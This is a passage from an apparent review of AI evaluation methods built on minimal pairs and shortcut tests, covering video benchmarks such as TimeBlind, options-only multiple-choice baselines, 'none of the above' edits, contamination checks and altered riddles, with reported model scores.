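GPT-4o got 81.6% of individual answers right, but got all four right in only 39.6% of groups. The best of the 55 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 86.1% and 55.1% on these two measures, and people scored 97.5% and 92.1%. The selection of images probably widened the gap between people and models, because CLIP or a similar model had confused the images in every pair, and many of the tested models use a version of CLIP to process images. Gardner and colleagues did not use models to edit their contrast sets, to avoid this kind of bias.

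### Minimal Video Pairs

A single video frame can be enough for a plausible guess. A model shown a hand on a half-open drawer may answer "opening" without checking which way the drawer moves. In *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out such answers with a benchmark of about 55,000 multiple-choice questions on videos from nine existing collections.

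| Subject | Video collections | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| People handling objects | Perception Test, Something-Something v2 | 14,046 |
| A robot arm moving objects | Language Table | 25,796 |
| Intuitive physics and collisions | IntPhys, InfLevel, GRASP, CLEVRER | 12,220 |
| Reasoning about time | STAR, Vinoground | 2,766 |

Each video has a similar-looking partner with the same question but the opposite correct answer. A research lab at Meta built the benchmark from existing videos, without filming or editing any for this purpose. Meta's *Leaderboard* explains that the team paired the videos automatically. The labels in the original collections presumably supplied many of the answers. Something-Something v2, for example, names the action in each clip, so a program can look for two similar clips with opposite actions.

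Automatic matching produced more than 27,000 pairs, but it gives less control than filming. Two clips from a collection can differ in lighting, camera position or background objects. Nearly half the questions come from one source, Language Table, so an average over all questions depends heavily on how well a model follows a robot arm.

The score is pair accuracy, so guessing yields 25%. People scored 92.9%, and the best open model in the original study scored 40.2%. A model could reach 40.2% by solving about 20% of the pairs and guessing independently on the rest. If it instead gave the same answer twice on every pair it couldn't solve, it would have to solve 40.2% of them.

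Scores have risen since then. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the report on a video model also from Meta, gives a score of 44.5%. In *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), Kim, Kim and Choi tested a range of open models in November 2026. Two of their own models, with four and eight billion parameters, each scored 58.1%, and the best of the other open models, PLM-8B, scored 49.0%. A score of 58.1% is still far from human performance, and by the same arithmetic, a model could reach it by solving 44% of the pairs and guessing on the others.

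The new models had an advantage from their training. Some of their training clips came from the training portions of Something-Something v2 and CLEVRER, which also supply videos for Minimal Video Pairs. They were also trained on questions built the same way, in which altered copies of a clip had different answers. Their score therefore shows how well a small model can do after training for this kind of task. The comparison includes no large commercial systems.

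A newer commercial model, GPT-5.5, did badly on *Physion++*, another set of paired videos, which tests predictions about colliding objects. In each matched pair, the objects start the final phase from the same positions but differ in a hidden physical property, such as friction, so the outcomes differ. According to *PhysMind* (2026), GPT-5.5 predicted both outcomes correctly in 22.4% of pairs, slightly below the 22.9% for random guessing. The paper's own system, which builds a simulation from the video, scored 27.1%. The task requires a model to work out the hidden property from earlier motion and then predict a collision, so a model could see every movement clearly and still fail.

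### TimeBlind

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a smaller but much more tightly controlled test. Each of its 600 groups has two videos that show the same people, objects and background and differ only in how something unfolds over time. As in NaturalBench, each group also has two questions, and each question has opposite answers for the two videos. In one group, a girl walking in a park gradually speeds up in one video and gradually slows down in the other. The questions are "Does the girl gradually speed up?" and "Does the girl gradually slow down?"

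The groups cover three subjects. "Events" are about what happens, such as whether a man opens or closes a door. "Event attributes" are about how it happens, including its speed, force, direction and number of repetitions. "Structural event logic" is about relations between events, such as whether a person picks up a book and a cup at the same time or one after the other, or which of two button presses turned off a light.

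The team built the groups in three stages:

1. GPT-5 wrote pairs of video descriptions and questions from definitions of the subjects. The instructions required each answer to change between the videos, and also between the two questions about the same video.
2. The team found or made videos to match. Ten volunteers filmed 57.7% of them, 24.0% came from the internet, and 18.3% came from simulation software such as Unity. For internet clips, the team took both members from the same source video where possible.
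3. Two annotators reviewed each group independently, checking that the static content matched, that only the intended difference remained, and that the questions had clear answers. The team kept a group only if both approved every part of it. The annotators agreed 94.3% of the time, and the reviews took 62 hours in total.

GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so it might have had an advantage on its own questions. Li and colleagues checked this with 50 new groups based on human-written descriptions. GPT-5 scored 48.0% on these and 46.3% on the main set. This shows no sign of an advantage, though 50 groups are too few to detect a small one.

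Four other people then took the test. Each saw only one of the four video-question combinations in a group, so nobody could compare the two videos. The models also received one video and one question at a time. The table gives four measures of the same answers, in per cent.

| | Single answers | Both questions on a video | Pair accuracy (one question, both videos) | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
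| People | 99.3 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.2 | 66.0 | 60.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 58.5 | 46.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 68.7 | 52.4 | 41.0 | 31.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 | 38.5 | 30.6 | 13.6 |
| Independent guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro is 23 points behind people when answers are scored individually and 50 points behind when all four must be correct. GPT-5 leads the models on individual answers and Gemini leads on all four, but Gemini's lead is not statistically significant.

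Gemini's 48.2% is lower than its 76.2% accuracy partly because a group counts only if all four answers are right. If its errors were independent, 76.2% accuracy would give all four right in about 34% of groups. The actual figure is higher, so its correct answers cluster in certain groups. The 48.2% is a better estimate than 76.2% of how often Gemini can tell the two videos apart, but it counts one wrong answer in four as a complete failure.

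The 6.3% chance level assumes four independent guesses. But a model that guesses once per video whether the girl is speeding up, and answers both questions about that video accordingly, makes only two guesses per group and gets all four answers right 25% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 13.6% is about twice the official chance level but well below that 25%.

All the models did better on two questions about one video than on one question about two videos. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to follow patterns in the text than to misread what they see. But misreading the videos could also produce this result. A model that perceives both videos as "speeding up" will answer both questions correctly for one video and both incorrectly for the other. It will score 50% on the first measure and 0% on the second, even if the wording of the questions doesn't bias its answers.

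The clips last 8.5 seconds on average, and filming matched copies of a long video would be much harder. *Diagnosing and Correcting Bias in MLLM for Long Video Understanding* uses videos that average 15 minutes, with single items instead of pairs, and annotators mark the part of each video that contains the evidence.

### Strong priors and weak perception

A model that gives the same answer to both videos may have detected the difference but disregarded it, or it may have missed the difference and fallen back on a prior. The second case involves both weak perception and reliance on a prior, so these causes are hard to separate.

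Both of TimeBlind's question formats have two possible answers, so getting exactly one member of a pair right again means giving the same answer twice. In the table, Gemini did this on 32.0% of pairs and GPT-5 on 37.6%. They got both members wrong, by swapping the two answers, on 7.8% and 3.9%. If they had guessed at random on the pairs they couldn't solve, they would have repeated an answer only twice as often as they swapped them. Gemini's ratio is about four to one and GPT-5's nearly ten to one, so both tended to settle on one answer when they failed. The scores don't show whether they had noticed the difference between the videos.

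An experiment in *NaturalBench* compares the probabilities a model gives "yes" for the two pictures in a pair. Suppose the probability is 90% for the picture where "yes" is correct and 70% for the picture where "no" is correct. The model will answer "yes" to both, even though it gave "yes" a higher probability for the right picture. The researchers therefore adjusted the threshold for "yes" within each pair so that the model had to give different answers. The result then depended only on which picture had the higher probability.

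Under this rule, GPT-4o's pair accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and the larger LLaVA-1.5 model's rose from 38.6% to 86.2%. Part of the rise is automatic, since a model that must give two different answers has a 50% chance of getting both right by guessing. After allowing for guessing, the results imply that GPT-4o ranked the pictures correctly in about 88% of pairs and LLaVA-1.5 in about 72%. The models therefore had much of the information they needed, but a bias toward one answer hid it.

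A model could not achieve the adjusted scores in use, because setting the threshold requires having both pictures. The scores also don't show how clearly the model detected the difference between them. A shift from 90% to 70% might come from a clear visual signal that a strong prior outweighed, or from a weak signal that was barely enough to get the order right.

The number of video frames a model receives affects its score. Li and colleagues gave models one frame per second by default, which is eight or nine frames for a typical clip, and a quick movement can fall between them. At five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro's score for all four answers rose from 48.2% to 56.2%, and GPT-5's from 46.3% to 51.0%, so some of the original failures came from having too few frames. At ten frames per second the scores fell to 49.7% and 49.3%, so adding frames didn't solve the problem by itself.

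More reasoning also helped somewhat. On a random 30% of the groups, Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, improved from 25.6% to 36.1% when it reasoned before answering, and GPT-5 improved from 46.7% to 50.0%. These gains can't come from extra visual input, since the number of frames stayed the same.

The models' strengths also differed by subject. Gemini got all four answers right in 57.1% of the speed groups, compared with 21.4% for GPT-5, but GPT-5 led on direction of motion, 40.0% to 24.3%. A general habit of saying "yes" would not easily produce this pattern, which looks more like a difference in what the models perceive. The size of the speed gap is uncertain, however, because the percentages imply that there were probably only 28 speed groups.

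*PhysMind* checks whether models knew which objects to watch. In *Physion++*, brief red and yellow cues mark the two relevant objects. The researchers reran four models with the colours kept on the objects throughout. Gemini-3-Flash improved modestly overall, but its pair accuracy on one type of scene rose by 28 points. The other three models gained almost nothing or got slightly worse. Losing track of the marked objects explains some failures, but apparently a minority.

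Kim and colleagues examined where in the models the information disappears. A video model has an encoder, which turns frames into lists of numbers, and a language model, which receives those numbers through a connecting layer and writes the answer. The researchers used 540 items in which the same clip appears twice in one picture, at equal or different speeds. The model must say whether one copy is faster, slower or the same, so guessing scores 33.3%. At each stage, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the numbers at that point.

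With V-JEPA, an encoder trained on video without captions, the probe was right 86.7% of the time, and still 83.5% after the connecting layer. The language model therefore received the information about speed but failed to use it. At the position where the model produces its answer, the probe's accuracy fell to between 47% and 54%, and the model's actual answers were right only 33.7% of the time. In 89% of cases, the model gave the same answer to a clip and a copy with altered timing.

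SigLIP is an encoder that processes each frame separately and was trained to match images to text. With it, no probe exceeded 40% at any stage, so the information was largely missing from the start, at least in a form the probes could find.

Kim and colleagues confirmed the difference by adding training questions whose answers depended on how a clip had been altered, such as by changing its speed. At the same early point in training, the V-JEPA model's accuracy on the 540 items rose to 92.8%, while the SigLIP model stayed near chance. But by the end of training, the SigLIP model reached 55.7% on unfamiliar speed ratios, so its encoder had preserved some usable information that the probe did not detect.

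A successful probe is also limited as evidence, because it learns from labelled examples of the exact task, which the language model hadn't had before the additional training. The 86.7% therefore shows that information about speed was present, but the language model would have needed to learn how to read it. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) applies a similar approach to Minimal Video Pairs. It leaves out the language model, trains probes on the encoder to judge whether an event is physically possible, and converts the results back into answers so it can still score them in pairs.

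Each explanation is therefore correct for some models and tasks. For the older image models in NaturalBench, a bias toward one answer accounts for many failures. In the speed experiment, one encoder lost most of the information and the other kept it, but people could not have distinguished the models by pair accuracy alone, because both answered at chance before the additional training.

### An audit of 115 video benchmarks

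Most video benchmarks don't include paired videos. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) lists text-only, single-frame and shuffled-order baselines as ways to find shortcuts in them. In October 2026, Song and colleagues used all three to audit 115 benchmarks, taking up to 300 questions from each.

The attacks fall into five levels, each giving the attacker more to use. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where an attacker comes within five percentage points of the reference score, or beats it. For most benchmarks, the reference is the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames of the video.

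| Level | What the attacker can use | Benchmarks that break |
|---|---|---|
| Option | The answer options | 17 |
| Text | The question as well | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions in the benchmark and their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or written captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | The frames in shuffled order, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| Unbroken | | 38 |

The 35 benchmarks that break without the video all do so at the first three levels, which include no frames. Of the benchmarks released up to 2024, 19% broke before the attacker saw a frame, compared with 34% of those from 2025 and 2026. Song and colleagues suggest that using language models to write questions may be a reason, since the text they produce can make the answer recoverable. NaturalBench and TimeBlind also used language models to write questions, but they require opposite answers to the same question, which removes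 most of what a blind model could gain from the wording.

A break at the frame level is weaker evidence of a shortcut. Captions came within five points of the reference on 23 of the 78 benchmarks with complete results, and a single frame did so on only eight. But 32 captions can describe how a scene changes, so they preserve some of the video's content. Claude Opus 5 read the captions while Gemini 3.5 Flash watched the video, so a difference between the two models could also explain part of the result.

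On 51 benchmarks that remained after the earlier levels, the model kept a median of 96% of its full-video accuracy when the frames were shuffled. That suggests most of these tests barely depend on the order of events. But this percentage, like the ratio in *Mirage*, includes correct guesses. A model that scores 60% on a two-choice test and 57.6% after shuffling has kept 96% of its accuracy but lost almost a quarter of its margin over chance.

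Many video benchmarks also aren't meant to test order. For example, shuffling the frames shouldn't affect whether a model can answer a question about the colour of a car. Seven of the benchmarks described in their papers as tests of temporal reasoning reached this level, and the model lost at least a quarter of its accuracy on six of them.

GPT-5, a frontier model, does not do well on the video test TimeBlind without watching the videos. Li and colleagues gave the model the questions with no visual input, with one random frame, and with the frames shuffled.

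| GPT-5's input | Single answers | Pair accuracy | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 77.3% | 58.5% | 46.3% |
| Question only | 47.3% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| One frame | 52.2% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6% | 10.7% | 3.0% |

Without the video, single-answer accuracy is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Shuffling the frames has nearly the same effect as removing them, as it should in a test of timing. These results rule out the shortcuts that work on many of the benchmarks in the audit, but they can't rule out every shortcut.

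### Why filtering can destroy pairs

Song and colleagues also used their attacks to filter questions for a new benchmark, Video-Index. They had Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, answer each question from the text alone, the options alone and a single frame, and discarded any question it got right. Further attacks gave a still smaller model all the frames, in order and shuffled. The attacks together removed 76% of the distinct questions, and the researchers then selected 840 of the hardest that remained.

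Filtering out questions that a model answers correctly without the video works against minimal pairs. Given two options and no video, a model that always picks its most likely answer gets exactly one member of each pair right. The filter discards that member and keeps the one whose correct answer the model considers less likely. If a researcher filtered a whole paired benchmark this way, the less expected answer would always be correct, and a model could exploit that pattern without watching the videos.

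Removing duplicates can cause similar damage because the two items in a minimal pair are near-duplicates by design. The paired videos in TimeBlind have an average similarity of 0.971, on a scale where identical videos score 1. For their audit, Song and colleagues kept one item from each group of near-duplicates within a benchmark. This removed only 1.1% of the sampled items, but any minimal pair in such a group would have lost a member.

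Even plain random sampling breaks up most pairs. If a researcher drew 300 of TimeBlind's 2,400 video-question combinations at random, each sampled combination would have only about a one in eight chance of its partner, the same question about the other video, also being in the sample. The sample would still give a fair estimate of single-answer accuracy. To estimate pair accuracy efficiently, the researcher has to sample whole pairs, and to estimate the score on all four answers efficiently, the researcher has to sample whole groups.

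## Multiple-choice questions with the question or the right option changed

Models often pick the right option in text-only multiple-choice tests without seeing the question, a weakness these tests share with the video benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested this by giving models only the options. The models often beat a majority baseline, which always picks the most frequent answer, although without the question they should have done only about as well.

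Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, ran a similar test on 17 open models and six benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a four-option test of common sense, the small model InternLM-2.5-7B scored 89.2% with the question and 74.9% without it. Training a model to answer from the options alone raises scores without the question further. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 87% on HellaSwag after such training, and 93% on GoldenSwag, a filtered version of the same test.

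To check whether a model ignores the question when it has one, researchers need pairs of items with the same options but different answers.

### Finding pairs by graph matching

Even experts find it difficult to write good wrong options. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, therefore looked for pairs in tests that already existed. They pooled 7,611 questions from six commonsense datasets and searched them in four steps:

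1. They treated each item as a point in a graph.
2. They drew a line between two items if the right answer to each one appeared among the wrong options of the other.
3. They computed a maximum matching, which is the largest set of lines that uses no item twice.
4. For each line in the matching, they kept both questions and gave them the same two options, namely the two right answers.

One question in the pool asks what some aerosols can block to lower temperatures, with the options rainfall, visibility, the sun and pressure. Another asks what increases moisture, with the options density, the sun, wind and rain. "The sun" is the right answer to the first question and a wrong option in the second. "Rain" is the right answer to the second, and "rainfall" is a wrong option in the first. In the contrast set, both questions have the options "the sun" and "rain". The program matched "rain" to "rainfall"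 by turning each phrase into a list of numbers and accepting a similarity of at least 0.85.

The questions in a pair can have completely different wording, so these are not minimal edits. But a model that uses only the options can still do no better than chance. The search also ensures that each wrong option, or a close synonym, was already a wrong option for that question, which makes the option plausible and less likely to be a second right answer.

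The search produced 820 questions, or 410 pairs. CommonsenseQA supplied 377 of the questions, and QASC, a science test, supplied 285. Physical IQa made up almost a quarter of the pool but supplied only four questions, presumably because its options rarely recur in other items. The contrast set therefore mostly represents tests with short, reusable options.

To check quality, three doctoral students compared 50 of the questions with versions whose wrong option was a random right answer from the same dataset. All three found the mined wrong options significantly more plausible.

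Balepur and Rudinger then tested 12 models from six families, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Gemma. Models that did well on the original tests also tended to do well without the question, so the shortcut could have explained their high ranks. If one model had relied on the shortcut much more than the others, it would have ranked lower on the contrast set than on the original tests.

No model dropped markedly. The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which takes the number of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. It was 0.88 when the prompt contained five worked examples and 0.91 when it contained ten. If there were no ties, the rankings put only four of the 66 pairs formed by the twelve models in opposite orders with five examples, and three with ten.

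Balepur and Rudinger conclude that these models do not rely on the options-only shortcut when they have the question. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the shortcut doesn't explain the models' ranking. If every model relied on it equally, all of them would lose accuracy on the contrast set, but their ranking would stay the same. Pair accuracy would have tested the conclusion more directly, but they report accuracy on single questions.

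### What a high blind score can consist of

A model can have a high blind score and still use the question when it is given one. Srikanth and Rudinger found much the same with premises. For example, a model may guess "the sun" from the options alone but choose "rain" when it is also given the question about moisture.

Answering blind may also require the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 newer models only the options from three benchmarks. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a school science test. Reasoning before answering raised blind accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. When the models also had the question, it raised accuracy in at least 25.

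The researchers then read 180 of the models' written reasoning traces for ARC. Some traces relied on trivial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the meaning of the real one 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. A trace may not describe how a model reached its answer, although these traces passed several checks. Leaked test items could help a model guess the question, but none of the guesses reproduced the original wording exactly.

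Changing the right option can reveal a trivial cue. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, with the options a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a related check to find flawed items. Given only the options, models choose an answer and guess the question, and another model judges whether the guess is equivalent to the original.

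More recent models can infer even more from the options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses 11,990 questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. One question is what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one changes "minor" to "various". Someone who knows the Civil Code could recognise the genuine legal phrase without seeing the question.

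Ovcharov tested Claude Haiku 4.5 eight times on each item without the question, with the options in random order, and removed every item it answered correctly at least five times. On the 8,128 remaining items, Haiku scored 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%, so removing the items that one model can guess doesn't stop stronger models from guessing many of the rest.

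Part of a blind score can come from a habit of choosing one position. If a model picks position *j* with frequency *q*ⱼ, and the right answer is there in a share *k*ⱼ of items, the habit alone earns

*h* = Σ *q*ⱼ*k*ⱼ

Llama 3.1 8B picked A for 92% of the items and scored 29.2%, close to the 28.7% expected from its letter preference alone. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 percentage points more than expected from its own letter preference. Only four of the 18 models Ovcharov tested exceeded their expected scores by more than 3.1 points.

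Ovcharov also tested for memorization by hiding a wrong option and asking the model to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the examination in training. But without the question, they were no more likely to answer those items correctly than the others. On LEXam, a law test with options such as "i and iii" that refer to statements in the question, accuracy without the question was at chance.

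Neither of these later studies repeated the test with mined pairs. They show that newer models can get more from the options alone, but not how much the models depend on this when they can also read the question.

### Contamination as a cause of blind answers

Cao and colleagues attribute most of models' success at answering from the options alone to contamination. They first shuffled the options, which barely changed the scores. Then they kept each right option but replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions in the same subject. Qwen2-72B's options-only score on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They suspected that the model remembered particular combinations of options.

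However, a model that tries to work out the missing question from the options would also do worse after this change. It could guess that London, Tokyo, Washington and Beijing belong to a question about capitals, but it could not guess the topic from a random mixture of options.

Their deliberate contamination experiment is better evidence. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on test items from 15 MMLU subjects and left out 15 others. Its blind accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on the subjects in the training data and from 27.7% to 36.5% on the others. Contamination can therefore cause a large rise in blind accuracy. The smaller rise on the other subjects suggests that the model also learned something general about MMLU's options. The experiment doesn't show how much contamination contributes to the blind scores of released models, and Ovcharov's memory test found no contribution.

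Cao and colleagues also built a detector that shuffles an item's options four times and flags the item as leaked if the model, when not given the question, picks the right option at least twice. They report that it flagged 85% of leaked items and about 26% of clean ones. But all the leaked items came from HellaSwag and all the clean ones from MMLU. The 87% score on HellaSwag shows that a model can learn that test's general cues from training on its options. The detector might therefore also flag HellaSwag items that the model had never seen, but the experiment didn't include any.

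### Replacing the right option with "None of the other answers"

A second kind of edit keeps the question but changes the right option. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced it with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. A model that only associates the question with a familiar answer can no longer find that answer in the list. It has to reject all the other options to be right.

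Errors on this edit are less informative than errors on an ordinary twin. The original answer is no longer among the options, so a model can't make an original-answer error, and its wrong choice doesn't show whether it remembered anything. The new option also has the same letter as the old one, so a model that had memorised only the letter of the answer would still be right.

The researchers tested 16 models on two sets of questions, each in English and Spanish. One was MMLU, with 13,346 usable questions in English and a professional Spanish translation. The other was UNED-Access 2024, a set of Spanish university entrance questions that had never been public, with a professional English translation. *None of the Others* (2025), an earlier version of the work, gives the detailed results. The table shows results for six of the models, with each test in its original language. The drop is the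 share of its original accuracy that a model lost.

| Model | MMLU, original → edited | Drop | UNED-Access, original → edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% → 60% | 17% | 77% → 65% | 16% |
| o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 27% | 93% → 79% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 84% → 58% | 31% | 84% → 69% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 40% | 53% | 89% → 62% | 30% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78% → 30% | 62% | 77% → 41% | 47% |
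| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66% → 9% | 86% | 68% → 10% | 85% |

Across all models, tests and languages, the drops ranged from 10% to 93%. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason, were among the most robust. Part of their advantage may come from checking the options one by one before answering, which the other models had little chance to do because the prompt asked for only the letter of the answer.

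Scores dropped by an average of 57% on the public test, MMLU, and 50% on the private test, a difference that Sánchez Salido and colleagues see as a sign of contamination. In the English versions, 13 of the 16 models had a larger drop on MMLU than on the private test. The private questions resemble control pairs, but the two tests differ in subject and difficulty, so the seven-point gap is only weak evidence of contamination. The 50% drop on private questions suggests that most of the effect has another cause.

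Comparing languages doesn't provide clearer evidence of memorisation. If models had memorised the questions, their accuracy should drop more in the original language than in translation. The 2025 version reports this pattern, but its average drops are slightly larger in translation on both tests. On MMLU, originally in English, the drop was 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On UNED-Access, originally in Spanish, it was 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English. The 2026 summary describes the differences between languages as minimal.

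### Avoiding the option, or finding elimination harder

GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9% on the edited MMLU questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that could no longer use a remembered answer would at worst have to guess, so this model must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary exams that such options are rarely correct.

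In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions suited to having an option replaced with "None of the above". Average accuracy was 73.8% on the standard questions, 67.4% when the phrase replaced a wrong option, and 35.0% when it replaced the right option and so became the correct answer.

A model that avoided "None of the above" only when guessing would not score this low. Suppose a model knows a share *K* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. A standard score of 73.8% then gives *K* + (1 − *K*)/4 = 0.738, so *K* is about 65%. If the model chose "None of the above" whenever it knew the answer was missing, and never as a guess, it would still score 65%. The models must therefore have failed the changed versions of many questions that they had answered correctly by more than luck.

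Wording and training both affect the result, which suggests that models tend to avoid the option. GPT-4o-mini scored 37.6% when the option read "Answer not found" and 49.4% with a phrase stating that none of the options was correct. Tam and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on questions with "None of the above" options. When the option was correct, the model's accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7%, while its standard score barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.6%. Apparently the model had not gained much knowledge but had become more likely to choose the option. It also chose the option more often when it was wrong, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 64.1% to 54.7%.

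Newer models also often fail to choose "none of the above" when it is correct, even on problems that are not edited exam questions. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on selection problems, some of which had no solution. When there was a solution, none of the models chose "none of the above". When there was none, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3%. These rates could be low partly because the models failed to notice that a problem had no solution, but not because they remembered a missing answer. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that video models give "none of the above" a very low probability, wherever it appears in the list.

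Elimination can also be harder than recognising the right answer. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models compare the options and choose the best one without deciding whether any is correct. This works on ordinary questions but fails when the right option is missing. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, found that 14 current models also depend on the options. When they removed the options from medical questions and asked for a free answer, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Avoidance of a "none" option cannot explain this drop, because there was no such option, so the models had evidently been using the options to find answers they could not produce unaided. Memory of the test contributed little to the standard scores, since accuracy held up on questions that the models could not reconstruct from the options.

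The results for o3-mini on the private UNED-Access questions, in English, fit this explanation. On a scale where guessing earns 0 and a perfect result earns 1, o3-mini scored 0.98 in mathematics both before and after the edit. Its score fell from 0.85 to 0.26 in psychology and from 0.65 to 0.05 in literature. A model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and find that it isn't listed, but in literature it may have to decide whether each remaining option is good enough. Contamination is unlikely to explain the difference, since all these questions were private.

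Some edited questions may have no clear right answer. Tam and colleagues cite a question asking for the name of an unborn vertebrate with the basic structure of its kind. If "none of the above" replaces "a fetus", "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. They used GPT-4o to find suitable questions, and it accepted an average of 73% per subject in science and mathematics but only 50% in the social sciences. These labels are rough, since people agreed with 72.4% of them in a sample. Sánchez Salido and colleagues excluded only questions whose options already included phrases such as "all of the above", which left about 95% of MMLU. The score drops they report therefore probably include some questions where the supposedly wrong choice was defensible.

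People can also find questions harder when "none of the above" is an option. Tam and colleagues cite an experiment in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when it was the right answer. The drop was smaller in *The effect of the number of distractors* (2021), where students got 87% of questions right without the option and between 81% and 85% with it.

Accuracy drops less when the questions are carefully selected and models have time to reason, but it still drops. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 68 medical questions in which "None of the other answers" replaced the right option and a clinician had confirmed that it was correct. Every model was asked to reason first. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, and Llama-3.3-70B from 80.9% to 42.6%. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions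 in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the same kind of replacement in 2,382 medical items and had 23 models answer without reasoning. Most of the models, including some of the most accurate, had difficulty recognising that the right answer was missing.

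## Familiar riddles with the trick removed

A riddle's answer is usually too odd to guess by chance, so it is easy to notice when a model repeats it for an altered riddle that it no longer fits. The model is also free to give a memorized answer, which it can't do on a multiple-choice question where "None of the other answers" has replaced the correct option.

In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the twin, he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday. *The Riddle Riddle* by Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) opens with this example, although in the version they tested he arrives on Sunday and stays one night. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer was enough.

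They put all 60 questions to nine models ten times each, which produced 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 adults at Princeton University, each of whom answered three riddles and three twins on paper. The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the twins. People did better on the twins, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the riddles.

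The researchers also recorded whether each answer was literal or "inventive", meaning that it relied on wordplay or some other unusual reading. Of the models' wrong answers to twins, 90.8% were inventive. This figure can include answers based on new tricks as well as original-answer errors, but it does show that the models usually failed by answering a plain question as if it had a trick.

### Whether the twins are harder

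People scored 30 points higher on the twins than on the original riddles, so it is unlikely that the models did worse on the twins because the edits had made the riddles harder or less clear. In the human checks on the 2020 contrast sets, people did slightly worse on the edited items, so those checks could only show that the models lost more accuracy than people did.

The comparison is weaker evidence that people reason more flexibly than models. Most participants apparently didn't know the riddles, and the researchers discarded eight responses from people who did. Someone who has never heard the riddle about a horse called Friday has no memorized answer to repeat, so the experiment can't rule out that people who know a riddle by heart would also get its twin wrong. The participants also saw riddles and twins mixed together, which could have alerted them that some questions had no trick,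 while the models saw each question separately.

### Completing a riddle from its opening words

The models may have remembered particular riddles, or they may have expected a trick in anything worded like a riddle. Control pairs would help to separate these explanations, but all 30 originals were public. Fascendini and colleagues instead measured how well each model remembered each riddle:

1. They cut the genuine riddle after the first 40% of its words. The tested cowboy riddle then reads "A cowboy rode into town on Sunday, he".
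2. They asked the model to continue the text exactly as the original goes.
3. They compared the continuation with the real ending using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A score of 1 means word-for-word reproduction, and they counted 0.8 or more as near-verbatim.
4. They checked whether a model's recall score for a riddle predicted its accuracy on that riddle and, in a separate analysis, on the twin.

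They chose 40% after trying several lengths. The first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle. After 60%, little remained except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?", which a model can guess without having seen the riddle. All nine models completed the riddle that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo), but none could complete certain others.

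| Model | Riddles recalled near-verbatim | Accuracy on riddles | Accuracy on twins |
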